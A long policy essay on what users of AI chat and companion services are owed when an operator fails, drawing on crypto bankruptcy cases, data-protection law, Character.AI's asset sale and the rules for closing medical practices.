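The US Congress has been considering similar protection in the Clarity Act, a wide-ranging crypto bill that also covers customer protection and the separation of assets (Amendment, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*). In September 2026, Senate Republicans were struggling to win support for their final draft (Law360, *Crypto Bill Faces Wide Criticism Ahead Of Initial Vote*). The newsletter crypto research regulation lab (2026) points out that the bill would give exchange customers first priority, but over a smaller pool of assets if the exchange had already misused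 their coins, as FTX did.

English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things and rights that the holder can enforce in court, such as debts. Crypto coins fit neither group. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither. The Act received Royal Assent and took effect on 2 December 2025 (Law Commission, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, 2025). It applies in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland, and leaves the courts to decide which things qualify.

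The Law Commission, the official body that recommended the Act, does not think pure information will ever qualify, because it is "neither rivalrous nor independent", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents someone else's. Wiggin, another law firm, says a file on a hard drive is not rivalrous, unlike a coin, which its owner cannot spend twice. Freshfields lists digital files, records and some in-game items among things that would remain outside the new category.

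The US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, covers stablecoins, which are coins that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with reserves such as cash and government debt. The Act takes effect no later than January 2027, under the commencement provision that CustomsMobile reproduces. Stablecoins have no federal deposit insurance (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*). Instead, if the issuer fails, holders have a claim on the reserves, shared in proportion to their holdings, that ranks ahead of all other claims (Counsel Stack, *12 U.S.C. § 5910*). According to the law firm Cadwalader, this includes the claims of the professionals who run the bankruptcy.

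Law professor Adam Levitin thinks this promise will fail. In *Sorry to Break It to You Geniuses* (Credit Slips, 2025), he argues that holders will in practice rank fifth, behind certain short-term lenders, whoever finances the company during its bankruptcy, the professionals who work on the bankruptcy, and banks or brokers that can deduct what they are owed from the reserves. The new priority applies only among unsecured claims, so secured lenders still come first. The Act restricts pledging the reserves as collateral, but with exceptions.

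Levitin's readers replied that another clause takes the reserves out of the estate, so that only holders have rights to them. He conceded that the clause matters, but argued that because a court can distribute only property that belongs to the estate, the reserves might sit frozen, with no money to pay anyone to hand them out. No large issuer has yet tested either view in a bankruptcy under the Act. Still, any scheme that sets assets aside for customers will have to give somebody both the authority and the money to return them.

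### Credits, chats and characters

Many AI services sell prepaid credits, which users spend to generate text, images or video. Of everything users leave with an operator, credits most resemble deposits in Celsius's Earn programme. The operator usually puts the money in its ordinary bank account and spends it on computing and wages, so when it fails, users have a claim against it but cannot identify any particular money as theirs.

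US law softens this for households by giving priority to up to $3,800 per person in prepayments for services meant for personal or family use. The translator who bought $500 of credits for her work would rank with ordinary creditors, while a neighbour who bought the same credits to make birthday cards might rank above her. Even the neighbour's priority is uncertain, because bankruptcy judges in Delaware have disagreed about whether gift cards, which credits resemble, qualify. Operators' terms often make credits non-refundable. Such a clause is fair to a customer who changes their mind, but much less obviously fair to one whose credits the operator can no longer honour.

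Credits are easier to value than many crypto assets. In the FTX case, Judge Dorsey had to price three tokens, one of which gave its holders discounts in a travel app. FTX held more than 95 per cent of each token, so there was hardly a market. FTX's experts valued two of the tokens at zero, while the creditors' experts valued their clients' holdings in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The obvious value of a purchased credit is what the user paid for it. Credits that the operator gave away as a promotion should probably be valued at zero, since otherwise they would reduce what paying users recover.

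An operator could protect paying users by holding their unspent balances in a trust account and moving money to its own account only as they use the service. With 10,000 users holding $30 each in credit, it would have to leave $300,000 untouched. This is a real cost for a start-up, which may be relying on that money to pay its staff. But the operator has not yet earned the money, and if it needs unspent balances to survive, its customers are in effect lending to it without knowing it.

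Unlike coins, chats and memories can be copied. A platform that owes 100 coins and holds 60 cannot repay everyone in full, but an operator with an intact database can give every user everything they stored, whatever it owes to other people. One user's copy does not reduce another's, and creditors lose almost nothing because the estate still has the original. This is the best argument for letting users export their records during a bankruptcy, because the usual objection, that helping one group takes money from another, is very weak here.

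Returning users' records to them does not settle who controls those records. A platform no longer has a coin once a customer withdraws it, but an AI operator still has a user's chats after the user downloads them and can pass them to a buyer. That leaves open who may read the chats, train models on them or resell them, and who can be made to delete them. Gendall relied on this difference when he rejected the argument that coins are mere information. He reasoned that information is not normally property, partly because people can duplicate it without limit, while each coin is unique on its own system.

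Treating chats as the user's property might still give the user some control, because a failed company's estate cannot sell what it does not own. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the country. In England, the Law Commission's view is against treating them as property. New Zealand's courts have treated digital files as property in a criminal case and in a civil claim for wrongful interference, because people can control them, exclude others from them and destroy them. A file of chats could qualify on that reasoning, but the user would still have to show that they owned the file on the operator's disk.

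Unlike the terms of Celsius's Earn programme, the terms of many AI services leave users with ownership of what they write. But they also give the operator a broad licence to use it, and often the right to transfer that licence with the business. The transfer clause matters in the United States, where courts generally require the copyright owner's consent to transfer a non-exclusive licence. Without such a clause, a user who wrote long, original messages might be able to object to the transfer. But copyright protects only the wording, so it would not stop a buyer from keeping a record that the user has depression.

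Character settings fall between coins and chats. Someone who writes a companion's life story can have a copy of that text, but not necessarily of the hidden instructions the operator added, which are the company's own work and may be part of what a buyer pays for. If the author of a published character could withdraw it when the company failed, other people who had talked to it every evening for a year would lose it. Authors should probably get their text back and be free to reuse it anywhere, while the service may keep running the character for people who already use it. An author who copied the character from a film has a weaker claim, because the studio may object both to the author reusing it and to the service running it.

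A model that an operator has tuned for a single customer, such as a law firm that supplied its own contracts, is much like a coin in a Custody account. The adjustments often sit in a separate file that the operator can hand over, although the firm will also need access to the underlying model to use them. It is much harder to identify what belongs to each user in a model tuned on everybody's chats. Gendall discussed the New Zealand gold dealer Goldcorp, whose customers had bought gold that the company never set aside for them. They failed to establish a trust, partly because nobody could identify the gold. Cryptopia's customers could share a common pool because the coins within each currency were interchangeable and the database recorded how many each person had. No database records what share of a model's weights came from one user, and that share could not run by itself anyway. Users who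 object to such a model can realistically ask only for money or for limits on its use.

### Separating records in advance

Dividing a shortage in proportion to what each user is owed is sensible for credits but pointless for chats, which need not run short. Valuing claims on the filing date also works poorly for chats. A companion's memory has no market price, and paying a court's estimate of its value would not help a user who wants to continue a conversation.

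The rule that carries over best is that a company should separate customers' property from its own while it is still solvent. An AI operator could state in its terms that it holds each user's records for that user and may use them only to run the service. It could store them apart from its training data, analytics and other business files, leave them off the list of assets it shows to lenders, and never offer them for sale. Cryptopia's customers won on evidence of this kind. Quoine's case shows that separate storage is not enough without a clear intention to hold the assets for someone else.

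This bargain would not suit every operator. One that trains its own models on users' chats is more like Celsius in its Earn programme, which gave customers rewards for letting the company use their coins. An AI user may get a free service instead. Offering this exchange is fine if people understand it, but the operator cannot plausibly claim to be only a custodian of records it has used for itself for years. It could offer both kinds of account, as Celsius did, and tell users plainly which one they have.

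Operators should also be unable to change their terms in their own favour as they approach failure. Celsius obtained title through an updated contract that customers had to accept to keep using their accounts. An AI operator could similarly weaken its privacy policy shortly before filing. Cryptopia changed its terms in customers' favour, and the liquidators' own lawyer accepted that existing customers could not object. A fair rule would apply improvements to old records immediately, but apply any new right for the operator only to records that users create after agreeing to it.

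Encryption could make the separation harder to undo. If the operator stores each user's chats under a key that only the user's login can unlock, a buyer of the database cannot read them until the user logs in again. Proton, a Swiss company, stores chats from its assistant Lumo in roughly this way. The model still needs readable text while it writes a reply, so the user has to trust the operator during that time, and someone who loses the key may lose their chat history. For the many people who stopped using a service years ago, the protection would be worth these drawbacks.

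Missing users need a separate rule. Cryptopia's liquidators asked whether the company could keep the coins of customers they could not identify. Justice Gendall decided that it could not, and that the coins should go through the procedure for missing beneficiaries of a trust, which starts with advertising for them. It is better to delete inactive AI accounts, because private conversations should not go to somebody else merely because their author has forgotten them.

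It also has to be clear whose records they are. Levitin complains that Congress never defined the "holder" of a stablecoin, so it is unclear whether an exchange or its customer should receive the money. The same problem arises when an employer buys an AI assistant for its staff, because the employer is the customer but an employee may have told the assistant about an illness. The contract should give the employer the work product, let employees take or delete what is personal, and say who decides when the two are mixed.

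Finally, a promise to keep what users have stored separate should be checked before the company fails, as FTX's customers found out too late. An outside auditor could pick a hundred AI accounts at random, ask the operator to restore their records from the separate store, and test whether the records are complete and whether staff who do not need to read them can do so.

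## Data export, transfer and deletion

A company that fails with its database intact can still give every user a full copy of their chats. Users need time to request the copy, another service that can read it, and a way to delete the data the company still holds.

Export gives a user a copy of their own records. Transfer moves the records to another operator, whether the user sends them or the failed company sells them. Deletion destroys the operator's copy, and is complete only if the backups are erased too. With plenty of time, a user can export, check that the file opens, load it into a new service and then delete the old account. Near a closure, each step takes up some of the remaining days. A user who deletes chats before exporting them can lose them for good, because an export cannot restore deleted chats, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. But if the user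 waits for the export before deleting, the company may sell the records in the meantime.

Users also want different things. A man who talks to one companion every evening wants his data transferred, while a former user who once confided in a "therapist" character and then left wants those conversations deleted. A court would fail one of them if it ordered the company to delete everything or let it transfer everything.

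### What a full export contains

A full export of a companion or an assistant would include:

- transcripts of both sides of every chat, with dates and the name of the model that wrote each reply
- saved memories
- character instructions, such as a companion's name, life story, manner and sample dialogue
- files, including uploads, generated images and voice recordings
- settings, and for an agent its connected accounts and unfinished tasks (but not passwords)

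Existing export tools leave out some user data. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, Claude users get their conversations, account data and voice recordings, but not the original files they uploaded. ChatGPT's export contains conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and a viewer that opens in a browser. People who use ChatGPT through an employer's business plan cannot export anything themselves and must ask whoever manages the workspace.

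Character instructions are the hardest part to get. Hobbyists exchange them as "character cards", small files that several companion programs can load. According to Chatbot Manager's *All Download Options*, the manual for an independent download tool, the tool can save any Character.AI character as a card, but the definition and sample messages may be hidden. Someone who has talked for a year to a character that another user wrote may therefore be able to save the conversation but not the instructions that shaped it.

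One way to judge a data export is to compare it with what the operator would give a buyer. *Character.AI Chat Auction* (Reyes, 2026) reports that Character.AI's buyer would receive users' chats, profiles, characters, IP addresses and risk scores. Users have at least as good a claim to see all of this data as the buyer does.

### Why the same records behave differently elsewhere

A user who moves all their data to another service will still get different replies. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, based on the text so far. Its weights determine those estimates, and two companies' models have different weights because they were trained on different material and rewarded for different styles of answer. Given the same life story and the same last message, one model may tease the user and another may offer a list of helplines.

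The software around the model matters too. Suppose a user's history runs to three million words, and the new service passes at most 300,000 of them to its model with each message. The service's search program then chooses which tenth of the history the model sees, and the old service probably chose differently. Many people who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o found the new model cold even though they still had their old chats in ChatGPT.

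Several companies nevertheless offer to import a rival's records. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, asking it to list everything it has stored about them. They then paste the answer into Claude. Willison (2026) points out that the feature is just a prompt. It therefore works only while the old service is running, and it depends on the old model listing its memories accurately. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep personal details. The tool would suit the translator with her glossaries better than someone trying to preserve an AI companion.

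A reporter who tried the tool for Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* found it surprisingly simple but did not measure how closely Claude then resembled the old assistant.

Google's tool is more useful after a failure because it can also read a saved file. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced in March that Google's assistant Gemini would accept whole chat histories from other services. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and the page gives steps for ChatGPT and Claude. Google excludes under-18s, work accounts and everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models, so users who leave a company because it is selling their chats may be giving Google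 training data. Anthropic does not currently let users load their own export into a second personal Claude account.

### What European law gives users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It also applies to operators outside the EU that offer services to people there. An operator normally has one month to answer a request, and can take two more if the request is complex or the operator has received many.

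Article 20, the right to portability, entitles people to the data they "provided", in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They may send it to another company, and the old operator must send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on the user's consent or a contract. Regulators read "provided" to include data the service observed, such as activity logs, but not data it inferred. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) argues that this leaves out much of what matters in an AI history, since the model generated half of it. Article 15, the right of access, partly fills the gap by entitling people to a copy of all personal data about them, including inferences, though not in a form that another service can load.

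Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example if they have withdrawn consent or the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The second ground would usually apply when a company closes permanently. The company may refuse if it needs the records for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation, so a family's lawsuit can prevent some chats from being deleted. The right does not cover truly anonymous data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

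| Record | Copy (Art. 15) | Portable file (Art. 20) | Erasure (Art. 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages, uploads and activity logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's replies | Where they concern the user | Doubtful | Where they concern the user |
| Inferred memories and risk scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operator's hidden instructions | Only parts about the user | No | Only parts about the user |

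The EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching between cloud services took effect on 12 September 2025, is more generous about replies. Customers may take "exportable data", which includes the output that their use of the service generates, but not the provider's trade secrets. The rules cover online software as well as rented computing, and private customers as well as firms. The Act does not mention chatbots, and a companion app's lawyers could argue that it provides conversation and not computing resources. Where the rules apply, they work like this:

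1. The customer gives notice that they want to switch. The contract cannot require more than two months.
2. The provider completes the switch within 30 days and keeps the service running meanwhile. If that is technically unfeasible, it must explain why within 14 working days, and can take up to seven months.
3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve their data.
4. After that, the provider erases it.

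A customer who gave two months' notice on 1 March could retrieve data until 30 June. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for a switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing from then on.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-made services and smaller providers, but only for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. The amendment would therefore make little difference to users of a start-up founded this year. A larger weakness is that the required periods protect customers who choose to leave a healthy provider. An operator that closes in ten days breaks the rules, but a claim against it is worth little by then.

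### State law, and who answers after a failure

The United States has no general federal right to export or delete personal data, but around twenty states give their residents both. California's law applies to companies with revenue above about $26 million a year, and to smaller ones that trade in the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn at least half their revenue from trading in personal data. Companies have 45 days to respond to a request, and can take 45 more. Californians can obtain the inferences a company has made about them, but can only require it to delete data it collected from them. Virginia's law also lets people have data deleted that the company obtained about them elsewhere, although the copy they can export covers only data they provided.

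Many of these laws do not count a transfer to the buyer of a bankrupt business as a "sale", so users cannot block it by opting out of sales. Since 2025 California has at least required the buyer to respect users' opt-outs. Washington State's health privacy law applies to companies regardless of revenue, covers data in backups and allows individuals to sue. It probably applies to a chat about self-harm with a "therapist" character.

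Under Chapter 11 the company's managers must keep answering users' export and deletion requests, because federal law requires a bankrupt business to operate under the state laws that bound it before. Under Chapter 7 the job falls to the trustee, usually a lawyer or an accountant, who may have no engineers left to search the database. Courts disagree about how far state law binds a trustee who is only selling the company's assets. A trustee could object that deleting chats destroys estate property. The automatic stay does not stop regulators from enforcing privacy law, but a user who sues over an ignored request may first need the bankruptcy judge's permission.

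In Europe the insolvency practitioner generally has to deal with users' requests about their data. The English High Court decided in 2013 that the duty to answer them belongs to the company in liquidation, not to its liquidators personally, which can leave a user with a claim against a company that has no money left. David Carroll, an American professor, was still waiting for his data from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica when it collapsed in 2018. The UK regulator had ordered its parent firm, SCL Elections, to answer him. In January 2019 a court fined the firm, by then in administration, £15,000 for ignoring the order, but the fine did not get Carroll his data.

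### Character.AI's export tool

An export from Character.AI can take three to four weeks, and the download link then works for seven days, according to the company's help centre, as reported by KQED and relayed by EshAlora. Unofficial guides give waits of hours to days, so many files may arrive sooner, but the longer wait is the safer assumption for anyone with a deadline.

A user who asked for a copy on 13 October, the day after the filing, could expect the file by 10 November, three weeks before the auction. Reyes pointed out on 25 November that a request made that day would probably miss the auction. The closing is the more important deadline because the buyer takes over the records then. The company expects it around 31 December, so users would need to ask by about 3 December, four weeks earlier, to expect their file in time. The company announced the winning bidder on 2 December, so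 users who wanted to know who would own their chats before deciding had about one day to ask.

A user who requests their data on 25 November might not receive the file until 23 December, and the link to it would expire on 30 December. Anyone who didn't check their email that week would have to ask again, and the second file might not arrive until late January, when the buyer would already have the chats.

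Users who deleted their accounts before exporting their data would save time but lose their copy. They also could not be sure that deletion would keep their data out of the sale, because, as Reyes notes, Character.AI does not say whether it does. According to EshAlora, one of the nine conditions the states set in October was that users could delete their data before any sale.

The records of users under 18 stay with the estate, while the website and apps that contain the export tool go to the buyer. Unless somebody arranges otherwise, the estate may hold years of these users' chats with no easy way to return them.

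Character.AI's tool is not unusually slow. Meta tells users of its AI products that a download link may take up to 30 days.

| Service | Stated wait for the file | Time to download it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3 to 4 weeks | 7 days |
| Meta AI | Up to 30 days | 4 days |
| ChatGPT | Up to 7 days | 24 hours |
| Claude | "A small delay" | 24 hours |

Meta's and Character.AI's time limits are both close to the GDPR's one month, which suits a company that expects to be running next year but not one with weeks left. Export tools also fail. In *ChatGPT Export Data to Email Not Working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users complained that their links never came, and one got an export to work only after deleting about 80 old chats. These are a few people's anecdotes, but users who could normally retry a failed export next month would lose their data permanently if the service closed first.

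### Selling the records of closed start-ups

Some firms that help start-ups close also sell the start-ups' code and workspace data to AI laboratories, MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026. These firms normally handle the last payroll, taxes and payments to investors. One of them, SimpleClosure, has a product called Asset Hub that, according to Gizmodo, lets start-ups license their source code, documents, internal messages and emails.

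AI labs want this material because agents learn office work better from real examples than from invented ones. Forbes described one product for the labs, a mock holding company where agents practise tasks such as managing complicated calendars. The article, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*, also quotes SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, calling the interest from AI companies "insane".

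These are the company's own working records, not its customers' accounts. But staff copy customers' words into support emails, bug reports and chat channels, so what a user told a companion app on their worst night may survive in a thread about why the app crashed. SimpleClosure says that it removes personally identifiable information, but when Asset Hub launched, parts of it were still in testing because of that work. Software can find names and telephone numbers fairly easily. It is much worse at noticing when a description, such as the vet on a particular island whose husband has just left, could fit only one person.

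The law gives users little help here. Many small start-ups fall below the thresholds in state privacy laws. California's law requires the companies it covers to pass deletion requests on to those who bought the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but by then the laboratory may already have trained a model on the data. A dissolved Delaware company legally survives for three years to settle its affairs, so a user can still write to it, though perhaps nobody will read the request. Operators could avoid most of the problem by promising in their terms to remove customers' content from workspace data before any sale, and by requiring the wind-down firm to do the same in its contract.

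### A minimum standard and its costs

A reasonable minimum for any operator that charges money or markets itself to dependent users would be:

- **Contents:** everything in the list of a full export, except other people's private material and the operator's trade secrets.
- **Format:** one version that a person can read, and one that another program can load.
- **Speed:** seven days in ordinary times and three once the operator has announced a closure or filed for bankruptcy, with at least 30 days to download the file.
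- **Pending requests:** the operator completes every request it received before the service stops or changes hands.
- **Deletion:** the user can order an export and a deletion together. The operator takes the records out of any sale, delivers the file, waits for the user to confirm that it opens, then deletes its own copy and reports what it had to keep.

With a combined request for export and deletion, Character.AI's users would not have had to choose between keeping a copy of their data and protecting their privacy. OpenAI already gives itself at most seven days to deliver a ChatGPT data export, and ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app.

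Operators may object to the cost of exporting chats. Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on the platform, according to company filings cited by KQED. If that means 10,000 words a day, a year of chat is about 20 megabytes of plain text. Sending that much to all 12 million monthly users would take 240 terabytes and cost between $12,000 and $22,000 at typical cloud prices of five to nine cents a gigabyte. The company loses that much money in about two hours. Images and voice recordings would add to the cost, but programmers' time is the larger expense, so operators should build the export tool while they still employ programmers. A student's free app could reasonably offer only a plain text file.

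Security is a better objection, because an export puts years of private conversations into one file, and a jealous partner who knows the password could request it. A 30-day download period gives a thief more time than a 24-hour one. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the risk by requiring users to sign in to the same account before downloading. An operator could also alert the user on a second device and wait a day before releasing the file, which would still fit within a three-day limit. Closures attract fraudsters who send fake "save your chats" emails, so users should be able to start an export only from inside the app.

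Chats also contain information about other people. A user may have described a friend's abortion or pasted in a colleague's emails, and under Article 20 portability must not harm the rights of others. Returning this information to the user reveals nothing new to them, but sending it to another company creates a risk, because the friend never agreed to help train that company's model. An operator that imports chats should therefore use them only to serve the user who brought them.

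Operators will also want to keep their hidden instructions secret, partly because these can show people how to get round the safety limits. That is a fair reason to leave them out of an export while the company is trading. Once the company has closed for good and nobody has bought the instructions, it has little left to protect. A user who wants to rebuild a companion should then get them, except any passage that would help someone misuse another service.

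## Notice and handover: the rules for closing a medical practice

A copy of old conversations is little help to someone halfway through a course of treatment. Doctors have always retired, died and gone bankrupt while patients still needed them, so medicine has had much longer than the software industry to work out what a departing practitioner owes patients.

A doctor commits patient abandonment by ending care that a patient still needs without giving reasonable notice or providing a competent substitute. Both doctor and patient may end the relationship, but a Texas doctor who ends it without doing either acts unethically, according to Harris County Medical Society's *Patient-Physician Relationship*. Doctors are free to choose whom they treat, but Lagay (2001) explains in *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* that their duty begins when they take on a case, so it applies long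 before they consider closing the practice. A patient harmed by abandonment can sue, and the state medical board can discipline the doctor.

The American Medical Association's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires doctors to give patients enough notice to find another physician, and to help with the transfer where appropriate. The only psychiatrist in a rural county therefore owes more notice than a city dermatologist. Doctors must also tell new patients about anything foreseeable that might interrupt their care. In practice, many doctors give 30 days' notice and continue to treat emergencies during that time.

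### What a closing practice must do

State medical boards set specific steps for doctors to follow. The Texas Medical Board's rule in the Texas Administrative Code, *Physician Responsibilities when Leaving a Practice*, requires a departing doctor to write to every patient seen in the last two years. The doctor must also post a notice in the office and on the practice's website at least 30 days ahead. Patients must be told the departure date, how to obtain or transfer their records, where the doctor is going, and who will hold the records if custody changes. The rule exempts doctors who saw a patient only in an emergency room, or who only gave an anaesthetic or read a scan, presumably because those patients do not depend on them for continuing care.

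New Jersey's State Board of Medical Examiners requires direct notice only to patients treated in the six months before the closure, but the doctor must also advertise it in a newspaper once a month for three months afterwards. The doctor may not charge for a copy of records that the patient needs for further treatment. A patient who renews a prescription once a year would get a letter in Texas, but in New Jersey might learn of the closure only from a newspaper advertisement.

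Medical records still need a custodian after the doctor has gone. Texas doctors must keep them for seven years after the last treatment, according to the Texas Medical Board. If the doctor dies, the executor usually becomes the custodian, and if the doctor abandons the records, a custodian has to be found case by case. The custodian has 30 days to notify the board and the patients, under another section of the Texas Administrative Code. Patients who have lost track of their doctor can ask the board whether it knows of a custodian, but nobody provides that service for users of a closed app.

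Selling a practice usually avoids abandonment, because the same patients continue to receive care. The Texas Medical Association's *Patient Notification of Practice Transitions* warns of a problem if the new arrangement drops a group of patients, such as those with a particular insurer. Character.AI's sale drops a group in this way, since the buyer takes the adults' accounts but not those of users under 18. There were good reasons to leave out the children's records, but a doctor who left child patients out of a sale would have to arrange their care elsewhere.

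### When the health business is bankrupt

In 2005 Congress added several protections for patients to the Bankruptcy Code. *BAPCPA's Patient Care Ombudsman Requirements* (DeAngelis and Bridenhagen, 2008) describes patients as among the most vulnerable people bankruptcy affects.

Section 333, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the court to order the appointment of a patient care ombudsman within 30 days of the filing, unless it finds that patients do not need one. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care, represents patients' interests, and reports to the court at least every 60 days, or immediately if care is deteriorating badly. Character.AI's users had a privacy ombudsman but no patient care ombudsman.

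Section 704(a)(12) requires a trustee closing a health business to make all reasonable and best efforts to move patients to a nearby one that offers substantially similar services and reasonable care. In Chapter 11, the company's management has the same duty.

Section 351 covers records that the estate cannot afford to store. Before destroying them, the trustee must publish a newspaper notice, try to contact each patient directly, and give patients 365 days to claim their records, according to the US Code's *Disposal of patient records* (2019). According to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, newspaper notices rarely reach their audience and letters go to old addresses. Even so, a year is much longer than the seven days for which Character.AI's download links work.

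These protections are narrow. In 2023 a New York court excused an oral surgery practice from having an ombudsman because the practice had no history of poor care, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 333*. That test does more for patients of a bad practice that stays open than for patients of a good one that closes. Another institute article, *Does the Patient Care Ombudsman Statute Apply to Outpatient Facilities*, argues that Congress meant the statute to cover only inpatient facilities. A therapy app would have to overcome that argument and show that its main business was diagnosis or treatment, which apps that call themselves wellness tools have been careful to deny.

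### Steward's two hospitals

Steward Health Care, a Texas company with 31 hospitals and $9 billion of debt, entered Chapter 11 in May 2024. Its patients had nearly all the protections that users of a failed AI service lack. The hospitals held state licences, a patient care ombudsman was in place within weeks, and Massachusetts requires 120 days' notice before a hospital closes.

On 26 July Steward announced that Carney Hospital in Boston and Nashoba Valley Medical Center in Ayer would close around 31 August because neither had attracted a qualified bid. The governor insisted on the full 120 days' notice, according to WBUR's *Gov. Healey says Steward Health Care must give 120-day notice* (2024). The bankruptcy judge, Christopher Lopez, had already allowed the closures and waived the notice rules. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge approves Steward's plan to close 2 Massachusetts hospitals* reports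 that he called the decision "painful" but thought keeping them open would threaten Steward's other hospitals in the state. Steward told him it had no money to run them past August, and he doubted that two more weeks would make much difference, according to Healthcare Dive.

Carney lost $14.7 million before interest, tax and depreciation in the first five months of 2024, and Nashoba lost $2.3 million. At that rate, running them for 120 days from the announcement would have cost roughly $8 million more for Carney and a little over $1 million more for Nashoba. The real figures would probably have been higher, because staff leave a hospital that is closing. Even so, they would have been small compared with Steward's debts, but nobody provided the money. Massachusetts advanced about $30 million in health funding for the six hospitals that had prospective buyers.

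A shorter timetable also weakened the other steps. On 19 August, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Review of Transition and Closure Plan* (2024) found that Carney Hospital was an essential service. That finding let the state demand a plan but not keep the hospital open. The plan the state received did not name a company to handle medical records. Steward's telephone line for patients was due to open on 21 August, ten days before the hospital closed, and to run only during weekday working hours. Scheduled surgery had ended by then, according to the hospital's plan.

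In her first report, the ombudsman, Suzanne Koenig, had found no serious problems with care (CommonWealth Beacon, *What will happen to Carney Hospital?*). Five days before the closure, she warned in the *Supplemental Report of Suzanne Koenig, Patient Care Ombudsman* (2024) that Nashoba had the only emergency department within thirty minutes. Steward still needed a clear plan for old records and for helping patients find new providers. The previous weekend, a man with a gunshot wound had walked into Carney's emergency department. Koenig asked for 30 more days, or at least an ambulance at the entrance for a week after closing, for people who hadn't heard about the closure.

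The closures went ahead. A year later the median ambulance journey around Nashoba had risen from 12 to 17 minutes, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH (2025). Carney did get a records service, whose website promised copies within 30 days. Most of Steward's hospitals found new owners, but five, including these two, have closed since May 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. The duties to hand over patients and records survived the bankruptcy, though they were carried out in a hurry. The notice period, which cost the most, was lost at the first hearing. An AI operator's notice period would probably be lost too unless somebody had paid for it in advance.

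### Woebot and Second Sight

Woebot, a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements. The company emailed users at least nine weeks before the closure, and they could download their conversations until the last day. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July.

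Woebot Health did more than most start-ups and gave about twice the notice Texas requires of a doctor. It handled records less well. Between 30 June and 31 July the company still held conversations that users could no longer download, although nothing obvious prevented it from keeping downloads open. Anonymising a conversation about somebody's depression is also harder than deleting it.

An earlier withdrawal shows how an intermediary can help users. Racing Welfare, a British charity for people who work in horse racing, had offered Woebot to its members since 2020. On 5 April 2023 it told them that the app would stop on 24 April and directed them to its own telephone line, where trained counsellors answer at all hours (Racing Welfare, 2023). Nineteen days is short notice, but the charity knew its members and already employed counsellors they could call instead. In Ohio, clinicians had recommended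 Woebot to teenagers at their annual check-ups. When a program has reached its users through a clinic, the operator should tell the clinic first, so that it can call in the patients it is worried about.

Second Sight left its users far worse off. More than 350 people with a hereditary form of blindness had its Argus II implant, which turns images from a camera on a pair of glasses into electrical pulses to the retina. In March 2020 the company laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees and announced an "orderly wind-down". Patients told IEEE Spectrum that nobody had informed them, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. That November one man's processing unit shattered, and he had to appeal to the public to find a replacement. One of the patients, Ross Doerr, told Science Friday he had learned that "lifetime support" meant support for the life of the company.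 Patients could either leave the ageing device in the eye, where it might cause complications and interfere with MRI scans, or have surgery to remove it.

The company survived, and some support resumed with leftover parts after a corporate deal in 2023. *Orphan medical devices*, a 2026 paper on products for rare conditions, concludes that neither American nor European law required continued support in the years between. The surgeons still owed their patients care, but could not repair a device whose maker had stopped supporting it. Rules that bind only the doctor fail when treatment depends on another company's product, as it does when a clinic prescribes an AI program.

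### How well the medical rules fit

| | Doctor's practice | Woebot | Companion app | Argus II implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise that the responsible person could lose | Yes | No | No | No |
| What the provider knows about users | Names, addresses, diagnoses | Email addresses and chats | Often a nickname, an email address and chats | Implanted patients and their surgeons |
| A substitute of the same kind | Usually | Other programs or a therapist | Rarely | None |
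| Duty to continue or hand over care before closure | From the first appointment | Little beyond its own promises | Little beyond its own promises | None to keep supporting the device |

The most important difference is that an AI founder has no licence to lose. A doctor who vanishes may lose the right to work anywhere in the state, a threat that remains after the practice closes, whereas a founder whose companion app disappears can open another next month. The Steward case shows that licences don't help much when the money has run out, but most practices that close are solvent, and the rules work for them.

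An operator can reach its users more easily than a doctor can reach patients. It knows who logged in during the last two years, can email them all for a few dollars and can show a notice to everyone who opens the app. But it knows much less than a doctor about which of them are ill. Some people give a false name, and the signs that a user is in danger are scattered through conversations that staff should not read.

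A psychiatrist can take over another's patient because both trained in the same methods and can read the same notes. A user who has known an AI companion for three years cannot get that companion from a rival company, so operators could not meet a duty modelled on section 704(a)(12), which calls for "substantially similar" services. They should instead hand over the records and give users time to adjust.

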